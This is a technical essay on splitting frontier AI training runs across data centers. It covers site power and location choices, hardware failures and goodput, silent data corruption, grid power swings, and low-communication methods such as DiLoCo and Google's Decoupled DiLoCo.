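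The second half, that companies link sites only as a last resort, looks weaker. Microsoft had not exhausted either site when it announced the Wisconsin–Atlanta link, five months before the first Wisconsin building opened. At the same time, it is planning to enlarge the Wisconsin site sixfold.

Microsoft is more likely to have split training for speed than because of a hard limit on a single site. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites together passed 1,000 megawatts in June 2026, while Epoch AI doesn't expect Wisconsin alone to reach that level until 2028. Microsoft might have built Wisconsin faster if it hadn't also been building in Atlanta, so the split may have saved less than two years.

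The link alone doesn't refute Epoch AI's forecast, though, because the forecast was about training runs and Microsoft has not named a model it trained over the link.

Google had already split training much earlier, and at a smaller scale. When it announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, only one of the AI buildings that Epoch AI tracks at the seven Google campuses had opened, a 79-megawatt building at Papillion. Google must have trained Ultra mostly in older buildings, in places that Epoch AI doesn't track, or both. It is very unlikely that Google split the training because it had reached a gigawatt at one site.

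By the end of 2024, Papillion had three AI buildings and 237 megawatts of IT power. That would have been enough for most of Epoch AI's range for Gemini 2.5, 20 to 200 megawatts, if all the chips there had been free and of the right kind. But Epoch AI thinks the site holds three types of TPU.

A company can therefore run out of suitable chips at one site long before it runs out of power. OpenAI split GPT-4.5's training for a similar reason. Epoch AI suspects that Google split Gemini 2.5's training only among neighboring buildings. If so, the run still fits the forecast that companies prefer to train at one location.

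In each region, Google has added buildings, mostly of 65 to 110 megawatts, to several medium-sized campuses near each other instead of building one giant campus. This arrangement falls between one huge site and a network across the country. It gives Google much of the benefit of spreading out, such as access to more than one substation, while keeping signal delays under half a millisecond. Measured AI reports that Meta has done something similar at Prometheus, connecting its own buildings to rented data centers nearby.

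OpenAI's reasons for its choices in Texas are less clear. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft then arranged with Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, to use a 900-megawatt site next door. The developer Vantage is building another Stargate campus, of about 2 gigawatts, just across the county line. The area could evidently support more capacity, so a lack of power at Abilene probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision.

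Local politics can also limit a site. According to Epoch AI, Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a smaller Stargate site, has banned future data centers, and residents in Michigan oppose another Stargate site. A company with several sites is less exposed to one town's decision.

Linking still looks necessary for a training run at the 10-gigawatt scale Epoch AI had in mind. Such a run would need about half the power of all 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database, which total 20.4 gigawatts including cooling and other overhead. With the same overhead, the Wisconsin site would have about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028, so the run would need nearly four sites of that size.

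### What the campuses have in common

Even the smallest campus in the table, Lancaster, has 137 megawatts of IT power, and a single Google building has about as much power capacity as a small power plant. Each campus also has a known owner or tenant. Google's role became known even in Ohio, where it bought land through companies with names such as Montauk Innovations and Table Mountain Industries, and in Lincoln, where people knew its project only as "Agate" for years.

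Building at this scale produces public documents. Epoch AI used air permits for Omaha and Papillion, a rezoning approval for Lincoln, and a notice for Columbus about a new transmission line that would add 100 megawatts by July 2027. In July 2025, Google switched on 28 cooling fans in New Albany that people could hear almost half a mile away, although the city's limit for plainly audible noise is 50 feet. After residents complained to the city council, Google agreed to rebuild the cooling towers.

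This pattern comes partly from how Epoch AI chooses sites. It generally includes American data centers only if they will reach roughly 100 megawatts, and it warns that smaller ones are easy to miss. It estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The known candidates for the disclosed runs are therefore large, but small sites may also play a part in training. Some large sites are hard to measure too, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

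Outsiders are also much better at measuring a site's power than at finding out who uses it. Epoch AI calls OpenAI a "likely" user of both Fairwater sites, and at the Google campuses where it lists Google DeepMind as a user, it calls that use "speculative". In January 2026, vapor over the cooling towers at Council Bluffs suggested that two buildings were running close to full capacity, but it did not show whether their chips were training a model or whether chips at another campus were working on the same model.

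## What engineering keeps a split run working?

Most of the engineering that keeps a large synchronous run going deals with chips that break, slow down or miscalculate, and a company would need it even if all the chips were in one building. Nearly everything Google has published about keeping its Gemini runs going concerns these problems. Splitting a run among sites adds fewer tasks, mainly keeping traffic off the slow links between them. Synchronized chips also make a data center's power demand rise and fall sharply, and splitting the run only partly relieves that.

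### Why one bad chip holds up the others

The copies of the model wait for one another at every step, so a single failure can stop them all. Patel and colleagues write that without special software, one failed GPU among 100,000 makes all of them restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. The run then repeats everything it computed after that checkpoint.

Failures come more often as a cluster grows, because each additional chip is one more part that can break. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100 GPUs, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). That is one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours or so. The time between failures for a cluster of N GPUs with the same failure rate is:

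time between failures = 50,000 GPU-hours / N

This gives about 3 hours for Meta's cluster and 30 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. The effect on training depends on how much time each failure costs, including the time to repeat lost work. Engineers measure it as goodput, the share of a cluster's time that goes into training progress it keeps:

goodput = time between failures / (time between failures + time lost per failure)

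| GPUs | Time between failures | Goodput if each failure costs 10 minutes | Goodput if each failure costs 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 95 percent | over 99 percent |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 75 percent | 97 percent |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | 50 percent | 91 percent |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 23 percent | 75 percent |

Neither formula includes the number of sites, so a run on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour whether the GPUs were in one building or ten.

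The table is probably optimistic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and three other organizations, reports that ordinary synchronous training at about that scale made progress only 44 percent of the time. Each failure stalled the run for 10 minutes. By the formula above, that means a failure roughly every 8 minutes, nearly four times as often as the Llama 3.1 rate predicts. Repeated work, software faults or newer hardware could explain some of the difference.

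Network parts fail too. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication in training clusters, cites an estimate that even if each link between a GPU and a network switch lasted 5 years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in less than half an hour.

Parts that slow down without failing are harder to find. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average, enough to affect more than 800 five-second training steps. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which chips became slightly slower one after another over more than 11,000 steps. The cluster fell from 40 percent of its peak computing speed to 30 percent, losing a quarter of its output without stopping. Its speed recovered after ByteDance removed the slow chips and restarted from a checkpoint.

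### Spare copies in memory

Developers usually protect a training run against failures by saving the model's state to storage at regular intervals. According to *Gemini*, Google could not have kept goodput high this way at the scale of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google instead kept spare copies of the state in the chips' working memory, and the run recovered directly from an intact copy after a failure.

Data parallelism makes it easy to recover from a failure, because any healthy copy of the model is an up-to-date backup for a broken one. The run repeats little or no work, and the chips don't have to read trillions of numbers back from storage.

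The Gemini Team reported that goodput for its largest training job rose from 85 to 97 percent, even though the job used far more chips than Google's earlier PaLM and PaLM-2 models. Over 100 days, that would cut lost time from 15 days to 3.

The Gemini Team did not say where the spare copies were. *Multicluster training*, an online note that collects public statements, places several of them in the same superpod, which would keep recovery traffic off the links between data centers. Long links might have been able to carry it, though. The state of a model with 2 trillion parameters is 160 terabits at 10 bytes per parameter, five times the size of its gradient. A 400 Tbps link could carry that state in 0.4 seconds and a 10 Tbps link in 16 seconds.

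Recovery also needs working chips to replace the broken ones, so Google kept spare cubes of 64 chips in each superpod. Jouppi and colleagues explain that the weak point is often the host, an ordinary computer that controls four TPUs. A job on 2,048 chips needs 512 hosts. If each host works 99.9 percent of the time, all 512 work at once only about 60 percent of the time. If each works 99 percent of the time, all 512 almost never work at once.

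Google's optical switches greatly reduce this problem by connecting a spare cube in place of a faulty one. When a pod of Google's Ironwood chips runs four 2,048-chip jobs at once, 16 of its 144 cubes remain as spares. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google would need hosts that worked more than 99.9 percent of the time without the switches.

### Continuing with fewer chips

By Gemini 2.5, Google's run was losing hardware several times an hour, and waiting for the system to find and assign healthy machines could take 10 minutes or more each time. Google therefore changed its software so that the run continues without the affected group of chips, which it calls a slice. *Gemini 2.5* names this method slice-granularity elasticity.

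When a chip fails, the software takes tens of seconds to remove that chip's slice from the run and reorganize the remaining chips. Training then continues at about 97 percent of normal speed until the slice returns, which suggests a slice had roughly 3 percent of the chips in the run.

Suppose a run has three failures an hour and each repair takes 10 minutes. If all the chips wait for each repair, the run loses 30 minutes of every hour. With elasticity, it might lose 30 seconds per failure while the chips reorganize, plus 3 percent of its speed during the 30 minutes of repairs. The total loss is about two and a half minutes an hour.

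Google's measurements are close to this. The run spent 93.4 percent of its time computing. About half of the rest went to reorganizing chips, which took about 2 minutes an hour, equivalent to four 30-second interruptions. The other half went to rare cases in which elasticity failed.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a design in which copies of the model don't wait for each other. It points out that the batch shrinks while chips are missing. A batch that is 3 percent smaller makes the gradient only slightly noisier.

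Engineers have since brought a similar method to GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a system in which a failure takes only one copy of the model offline while the others keep training. Its version of all-reduce tolerates missing copies, and a repaired copy can catch up with little interruption to the others. The stall after each failure fell from 10 minutes to 3, and the share of time spent on effective training rose from 44 percent to 80 percent. The paper reports no meaningful loss of accuracy in the resulting model.

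These methods handle small failures best. If a run uses two equal sites and loses the link between them, its operators can either stop it or continue at half speed with half the batch. Google hasn't described how its software would respond to losing a whole site.

### Catching silent errors

A chip can also give a wrong result without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Small manufacturing defects or aging can cause it. In synchronous training, the all-reduce adds the wrong number into the gradient that every copy receives, so one faulty chip can damage the copies at every site in a single step.

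Silent data corruption is rare on any one chip, but Gemini Ultra used so many chips that the Gemini Team expected it to affect training every week or two. Patel and colleagues write that some errors show up as a sudden jump in the size of the gradient, but others don't. A jump can also have harmless causes, such as an unusual batch of data. Ordinary diagnostic tests also miss some faults. In tests by Patel and colleagues, Nvidia's diagnostic tool passed a system in which part of a network switch was producing wrong all-reduce results.

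Google's main defense is to make training deterministic, so that repeating a step with the same data gives exactly the same numbers. Engineers can then rerun a suspicious step. If the numbers change, the hardware is probably at fault; otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the data or the model. For Gemini 1.0, Google also scanned idle machines to find bad chips before using them in the run.

In earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours. The run had to stop during the search and then repeat every step that might have been corrupted. For Gemini 2.5, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. It also compared checksums, short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results, to find which chip was faulty. Google could usually identify the chip within minutes and remove it from the run.

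The software repeated about one step in 400, and 6 percent of those repeats involved corrupt hardware, so roughly one step in 6,700 was corrupt. Google didn't publish the length of a step, but if each took 5 seconds, the run would have had two or three corrupt steps a day. That is much more often than once every week or two, but one faulty chip can corrupt several steps, and better checks find more errors. Most alarms were false, but each one meant repeating only a single step.

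Repeating a step on the same chip may not expose a defect that gives the same wrong answer every time. Ironwood has two hardware checks for such defects. A self-test runs known patterns through the unit that does most of the arithmetic, both before a chip enters service and afterwards. In another part of the chip, a replay unit repeats randomly chosen calculations on different circuits that are idle, so the check doesn't slow training. Jouppi and colleagues report that the replay unit has found defective chips that passed every other test.

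### One program in charge

Google credits its Pathways software with making elasticity and the new error checks relatively simple to build. In many training systems, each machine runs its own copy of the training program, and the copies have to stay in sync. With Pathways, a single Python program directs every chip in the run, including those in other data centers.

When something breaks, all the remaining chips need the same information about which slice is missing, how to divide the batch and which step comes next. A single controller can work this out once and send it to all of them. It can also send small programs to the machines to look for slow chips or compare checksums, while a program on one machine would have data only on its own part of the run.

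This kind of central control depends on Google's ability to reach and trust every machine. Patel and colleagues considered Google's fault tolerance the best in the industry in 2024, partly because Google designs its own chips, builds its own servers and trains its own models. They also wrote that companies had effectively stopped publishing their fault-tolerance methods, so other developers may have similar software that outsiders don't know about.

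### Was Gemini 2.5's goodput 93 percent?

Jouppi and colleagues report a goodput of 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 and compare it with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller scale. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the Gemini 2.5 figure is the share of time the chips spent computing, including repeated work, while the Gemini 1.0 figure counts only time spent on useful new steps.

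About 4.5 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were repeats or rollbacks, which Google connects with fixing problems in the model itself. Leaving those out gives:

93.4 percent × (1 − 0.045) ≈ 89 percent

By the older definition, Google lost about 11 percent of its training time, compared with 3 percent for Gemini 1.0. Some of the 11 percent was unrelated to hardware, since engineers may choose to go back and change something when training goes badly.

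### OpenAI's preparations for GPT-4.5

OpenAI has published no goodput figure for GPT-4.5. The best account of its difficulties is the recorded conversation from April 2025, which Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* summarizes and quotes. The project began about two years before that conversation, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team spent about a year preparing for training, including several very large test runs. One speaker said the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort.

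Even so, OpenAI started the run with unsolved problems. Failure rates were high at first but later dropped significantly. The team attributed the early failures partly to a new generation of hardware whose faults it did not yet understand. Patel and colleagues describe the same pattern for GPUs in general, with many failures in the first weeks of use, few in the middle and more again as the chips wear out. Large developers run new chips hard before training so that weak ones fail early, but GPT-4.5 still had a difficult start.

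OpenAI's team took a long time to find one bug that crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough to ignore. Engineers voted on the likely cause, and the correct answer got the fewest votes. The bug was in torch.sum, a function that adds up numbers in PyTorch, the open-source software that many developers use to build AI models. OpenAI mostly used its own code for such operations and fell back on PyTorch's versions only in unusual cases, so it ended up using a part of PyTorch that few people use. Fixing the bug solved several problems that had looked unrelated.

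Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* instead describes the bug as silently producing wrong results. The engineers' own description of a crash is better evidence. Either way, the bug would have been just as troublesome in a single cluster.

Tootoonchian, the system architect, said that using several clusters required OpenAI to change its "approach to state management" and bring together many separate pieces of work in a short time. He didn't explain the change in detail. State normally means the parameters and other data that a run must keep and restore after a failure, so OpenAI probably had to rework how it stored, copied and recovered this data across clusters.

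Tootoonchian said that for the next tenfold increase in scale, he most needed fault tolerance. With OpenAI's earlier systems, he said, GPT-4.5 was "at the edge of what we could keep up with". He also wanted the network to work around its own faults so that the training program wouldn't have to. OpenAI has since worked on this and made a new networking method open source, according to the OpenAI Podcast's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*. One speaker said the work would be a success if researchers no longer needed to know which network protocol a cluster used.

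### Power swings

Synchronous training also affects the electricity grid. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains how, using data from large training jobs. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes, but its power can fall almost to the idle level while it waits for gradients. Because all the GPUs work in step, their demand rises and falls together.

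*EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw drops by about 80 percent, almost instantly, when it pauses to communicate. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so 50,000 of them could draw 35 megawatts and drop by 28 megawatts at each pause. Choukse and colleagues expect swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts for the largest jobs.

The timing of changes in power draw matters as much as their size. A grid tends to oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and regular pushes at one of them can build up a large movement, as they do on a playground swing. In Choukse and colleagues' published measurements, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines can oscillate at less than 1 cycle per second, and neighboring generators at about 1 to 2.5.

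The researchers also warn about damage to the shafts of power plant turbines. They put the shafts' natural frequencies at 7 cycles per second and above, so the main part of the measured power swings is too slow to match them. Sudden changes in power also contain faster components that could reach that range, but the evidence for the risk to transmission lines and neighboring generators is more direct.

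In January 2019, a faulty unit at a Florida gas power plant caused power to oscillate by about 200 megawatts until operators disconnected it. The oscillations caused no serious disruption, but a large training job could produce a bigger swing. More recently, grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centers to oscillations of about 1 cycle per second, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025).

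Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- **Filler work.** Software gives the GPUs pointless calculations whenever their activity drops. The researchers' version slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes energy and uses many ordinary processors. A fault in the filler program can also crash the training job.
- **A minimum power level.** Nvidia's GB200 chips can hold their power above a set floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90 percent of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5 percent.
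- **Energy storage in each rack.** Batteries or similar devices charge while the GPUs communicate and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy and could lower peak demand, but it costs more and takes up space.

Even with the minimum power level at its highest setting, a GPU's power can vary by about 20 percent of its rating, because it can briefly exceed that rating. A 100-megawatt job could therefore swing by 20 megawatts, which would exceed a utility limit of 10 megawatts. The researchers recommend combining energy storage with controls on the GPUs, plus a monitoring system that can slow or disconnect equipment if dangerous oscillations begin.

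Companies have started to use such methods. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes filler software that completely removed the training pulses on a "region-scale" cluster by drawing up to 800 watts to fill the gaps. EasyRider is a design for a rack power supply that spreads each sudden drop over tens of seconds.

Splitting a run helps with only part of the problem of power swings. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, says a large campus can put hundreds of megawatts or more of synchronized demand on a single substation. Two campuses of half the size would put half as much on each substation, but they would still pause for the same all-reduce. Their demand would rise and fall almost together, because signals between them are delayed by only a few milliseconds, while the power swings last at least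 a third of a second.

If the sites share a grid, the total power swing would be about the same as for one campus. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are both on the grid that serves most of the eastern United States. A poor connection between sites could make the swings worse, because chips that wait longer for gradients spend more time at low power. Sending gradients while the chips are still computing helps with both distance and power swings, and Choukse and colleagues recommend it to reduce the swings. They also call for less synchronous training methods, and a speaker in the GPT-4.5 conversation expected a future run on 10 million GPUs to be "semi-synchronous".

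### More chips or more distance?

The table separates the problems that come from using more chips from those that come from using more sites.

| Problem | Effect of more chips | Effect of more sites or longer links |
|---|---|---|
| Failed parts | Failures are more frequent | A few more parts that can fail, plus the risk of losing a whole site |
| Slow parts | One slow part delays more chips | Sites with different chips need different shares of the batch |
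| Silent data corruption | More frequent | Little or none |
| Power swings | Larger | Less on each substation, about the same on a shared grid |
| Time to exchange gradients | Shorter steps leave less time for it | Longer delays and less bandwidth |
| Lost data packets | More traffic that can go missing | More losses, which take longer to detect |

The first four problems are mostly about chips. Distance matters most in the last two, so engineers have to keep most traffic off the long links, as NVIDIA did with its three-step all-reduce.

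NVIDIA has proposed adding support for communication across data centers to NCCL, the library that most GPU clusters use for operations such as all-reduce. According to *Multicluster training*, this is a sign that training across data centers is becoming mainstream. If NVIDIA adds the support, companies that rent or buy its equipment could use a ready-made version of some of what Google and OpenAI had to build themselves.

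In Google's accounts, too, most of the difficulty comes from the number of chips. *Gemini* has several paragraphs on failures and corruption but little on distance beyond a statement that Google's network was good enough for synchronous training. Jouppi and colleagues go further, claiming that Google's systems can train across "multiple regions" with over 90 percent goodput "simply by using data parallelism". The source they cite, *Gemini 2.5*, mentions multiple data centers but not regions, and its goodput was slightly below 90 percent by the stricter definition.

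Google had spent years connecting its data centers before it trained Gemini, so some of the engineering that long distances require may already have been done when the training team needed it. A developer without such a network would also have to do that work.

Goodput also doesn't measure the cost of distance. If a long link makes every step 5 percent longer, those steps still count as useful time, so goodput doesn't change. A better measure is how much slower the same chips train when they are split between sites. In NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia, the slowdown was less than 4 percent. Ordinary synchronous training on about 100,000 GPUs lost 56 percent of its time, mainly to failures and slow recovery. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since NVIDIA used only 3,072 GPUs.

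## Can newer methods replace dedicated fiber with ordinary links?

Newer methods can already replace dedicated fiber with ordinary links for small models. In April 2026, Google reported training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbps, at least 80,000 times slower than the 400 Tbps that Microsoft has quoted for its AI WAN. Google's method trains copies of the model separately and combines their results gradually in the background. A frontier model would still need much faster links, and dividing a run among many separate copies tends to make the finished model slightly worse.

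### Combining results less often

Synchronous training needs fast links because the sites exchange gradients at every step. Patel and colleagues suggested in 2024 that buildings on one campus could combine their results often, campuses in the same region less often, and distant regions least often. Rarer exchanges also reduce delays from slow chips, because most slowdowns last only a few steps and are less likely to hold up an exchange.

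Training copies of a model separately is difficult because the copies diverge. Google used asynchronous training as early as 2012, with copies sending updates to central "parameter servers" without waiting for one another. According to Patel and colleagues, developers returned to synchronous training because newer model designs didn't learn reliably with the asynchronous method.

### The DiLoCo update

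Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way to limit the damage. The name is short for "distributed low-communication". All sites start with the same parameters, and each then trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Inside a site, the chips can use ordinary data and model parallelism. After H steps, the sites average the changes in their parameters and apply the result to the shared starting point. For M sites, the update is:

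change at site m: Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

average change: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_M) / M

new shared model: θ_new = θ_old − η × Δ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and η sets how much of the average change to apply. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The decreases are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If η is 0.7, the new shared value is 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.944, and both sites continue from there. The full method also uses momentum, which carries over part of the earlier changes. The researchers got poor results without it.

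The parameter changes are as large as a gradient, but the sites send them only once every H steps. When H is 500, the sites send 1/500 as much data as in ordinary data parallelism.

Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computation. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Exchanging data less often, by raising H from 50 to 1,000, cut the traffic by a factor of 20 but raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, one five-thousandth as many as Meta's Behemoth.

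### What do separate copies cost?

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the number of copies and model size affect quality. They trained models with up to 2.4 billion parameters as one, two, four or eight copies that combined results every 30 steps. The total amount of training text depended on the model's size but not on the number of copies. They then trained two larger models with up to four copies.

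The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data parallelism. Loss measures errors in predicting text, so a plus sign means a worse model.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | not tested |
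| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

Using more copies generally made the model worse, but less so for larger models. That improvement with size seems to stop at the bottom of the table, where four copies made the model 0.2 percent worse at 4 billion parameters and 0.3 percent worse at 10 billion. This may be because the researchers predicted the training settings for those two models from smaller ones instead of tuning them. Either way, the results don't show that the penalty disappears for a model with trillions of parameters.

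In the one-copy column, the model did better than data parallelism even though it had no other copies to exchange results with, so the extra update every 30 steps helps by itself. That gain hides part of the harm from splitting the run. At 2.4 billion parameters, eight copies were 1.1 percent worse than data parallelism but 1.5 percent worse than one copy with the same extra update.

A loss difference of 1.5 percent is more expensive than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as training runs grow. In the fit by Charles and colleagues, loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.096. Computation grew with the square of the number of parameters, because larger models also trained on more text. Making up the difference would therefore take:

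extra computation = 1.0147^(2 / 0.0961) ≈ 1.35

A run with eight copies would need about 35 percent more computation to match a run with one. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that eight copies would need 1.5 times as much, based on the same study. Extending the trend to 10,000 copies gives a factor of about 6, but this is a very long extrapolation from eight copies, and Epoch AI calls the estimate naive.

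Douillard and colleagues tried 64 copies of a model in 2023 and saw no serious loss of quality. But each additional copy brought its own data and computing power, so the test didn't measure how much dividing a fixed amount of work among more copies reduces quality.

Training separate copies can also save time. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than data parallelism does, and their fit implies that the best batch size roughly doubles from one copy to eight. Larger batches let a company use more chips at once, so a run could finish sooner even if it needed more computation in total.

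### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

The original DiLoCo has two weaknesses in a large run. The sites send everything at once, so the link needs a high peak speed even though the total traffic is small, and all the sites wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, addresses both.

Google divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner is an independent training job with its own data and at least one full copy of the model. Learners can be in different places and use different kinds of chips.

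The software divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments of similar size. Each learner sends one fragment per step, so sending the whole model takes 24 steps. The link carries a small, steady flow of data instead of a burst, and the learner keeps training while a fragment is in transit.

A central program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared version of the model. It collects the same fragment of the model from several learners, averages their changes and applies a DiLoCo update to that fragment. It then sends the new version back to the learners, which overwrite their own copies.

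The syncer waits for only a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, which Google set at one for most of its tests. A broken learner therefore can't stop the others.

**The grace window.** With a quorum of one, the syncer could end up updating the model from a single learner's work. To avoid this, it waits a little longer for more learners if it has time. Each exchange has to finish within two training steps, so:

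spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to exchange the fragment)

With five-second steps, one second to reach the quorum and three seconds for the exchange, six seconds are left over. The syncer uses only part of that time, and Google capped the wait at one step.

The syncer also gives more weight to learners that processed more text. A learner's weight is the number of tokens it processed multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. If a learner loses half its chips and processes half as many tokens in the same number of steps, its weight falls to a quarter. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from a healthy learner, which keeps training during the copy.

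Google tested the grace window with eight learners on two generations of TPU. The slowest learners were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of random variation in speed. When the syncer waited for all eight learners, goodput was 84 percent. With a quorum of one and no grace window, goodput rose to 100 percent, but the model's average score on vision benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window raised the score to 37.0 and kept goodput at 100 percent.

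### Comparison with data parallelism

Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on modified versions of its Gemma 4 models. The table shows average benchmark scores for three model sizes, with eight learners and no simulated failures.

| Parameters | Text, data parallelism | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision, data parallelism | Vision, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
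| 5 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The researchers conclude that the two methods match. That seems right for text, but Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower on vision at all three sizes, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. Some of this gap may be noise, since scores on individual benchmarks varied by several points between similar runs.

Longer training may also close the gap. When Google trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as in the table, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher on both text and vision. Using more learners seems to hurt performance. The small model's vision score fell from 37.6 to 33.6 with 16 learners instead of eight.

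Google also gave the same post-training to two versions of a 5-billion-parameter model, one trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and the other with data parallelism. The Decoupled DiLoCo version scored higher on a math benchmark (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

### Goodput with simulated chips

Decoupled DiLoCo should waste less time on hardware failures because each failure affects only one learner. Google estimated the benefit for simulated clusters of up to 2.4 million chips. Software generated a schedule of failures, and the researchers trained models on the order of a thousand real chips, shrinking the batch whenever the schedule included a failure.

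| Setup | 150,000 simulated chips | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learner, no elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One learner, with elasticity | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

A single learner with elasticity is ordinary data parallelism that keeps running without failed chips, as Google did for Gemini 2.5. At 2.4 million chips, a single elastic learner had a goodput of 40 percent, compared with 86 percent for 16 learners. Each of the 16 would have 150,000 chips, and a single learner of that size reached 88 percent, so goodput depends largely on how many chips have to stop together.

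The results depend on how often chips fail. Google assumed one failure per chip per year, so a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have a failure every 13 seconds. That per-chip rate is nearly six times the rate in Meta's Llama 3.1 run, but only about one and a half times the rate implied by the later figures for synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's public announcement of the method, shows a larger gap of 27 percent against 88 percent, which matches the case with 1.2 million chips and no elasticity. Google already had elasticity, so 58 percent is a fairer baseline than 27 percent.

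### The test across four regions

Google also tried the method over long distances with real hardware, training a conventional model with 12 billion parameters on eight learners, with one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. The training used 2 to 5 Gbps of bandwidth, which according to Douillard is about what existing internet connections between data centers can provide without new cables. It ran at about the same speed as it did with all eight learners in one data center.

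Douillard writes that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization methods. The comparison is with data parallelism over the same slow links, not inside one data center or over dedicated fiber. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning a large run would arrange enough bandwidth in advance.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar speed-up. At 16 bits per parameter, this model's gradient is 192 gigabits, which takes 38 seconds to send at 5 Gbps and 96 seconds at 2 Gbps. If computing one step took 4 seconds (an illustrative figure), data parallelism would need about 42 to 100 seconds per step, 10 to 25 times as long as the computation alone. With Decoupled DiLoCo, each learner sends a fragment of about 8 gigabits per step, which takes 1.6 to 4 seconds, while it computes the next step.

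Sending the whole gradient over a 400 Tbps link would take less than a millisecond, and most of the speed-up would disappear. The test therefore shows that Decoupled DiLoCo works over slow links, but not that it is faster than synchronous training over fast ones.

### What would a frontier model need?

The model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example has 72 trillion parameters, 6,000 times as many as Google's test model. Sending all 72 trillion once, at 16 bits each, would take 2.7 days at 5 Gbps and 6.7 days at 2 Gbps.

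Sending them in the background makes this easier, but not by enough. If the learners spread each exchange evenly over H steps, the bandwidth each one needs in each direction is:

bandwidth = (parameters × bits per parameter) / (H × step time)

The table uses Epoch AI's step time of 4.8 seconds. The last column assumes that learners compress each number to 4 bits. In Google's tests on a small model, 4-bit compression raised the loss by 0.09 percent and 2-bit compression by 32 percent.

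| Steps between exchanges (H) | Time to send the model | Bandwidth at 16 bits | Bandwidth at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.9 minutes | 10 Tbps | 2.5 Tbps |
| 300 | 24 minutes | 800 Gbps | 200 Gbps |
| 2,000 | 2.7 hours | 120 Gbps | 30 Gbps |
| 48,000 | 2.7 days | 5 Gbps | 1.25 Gbps |

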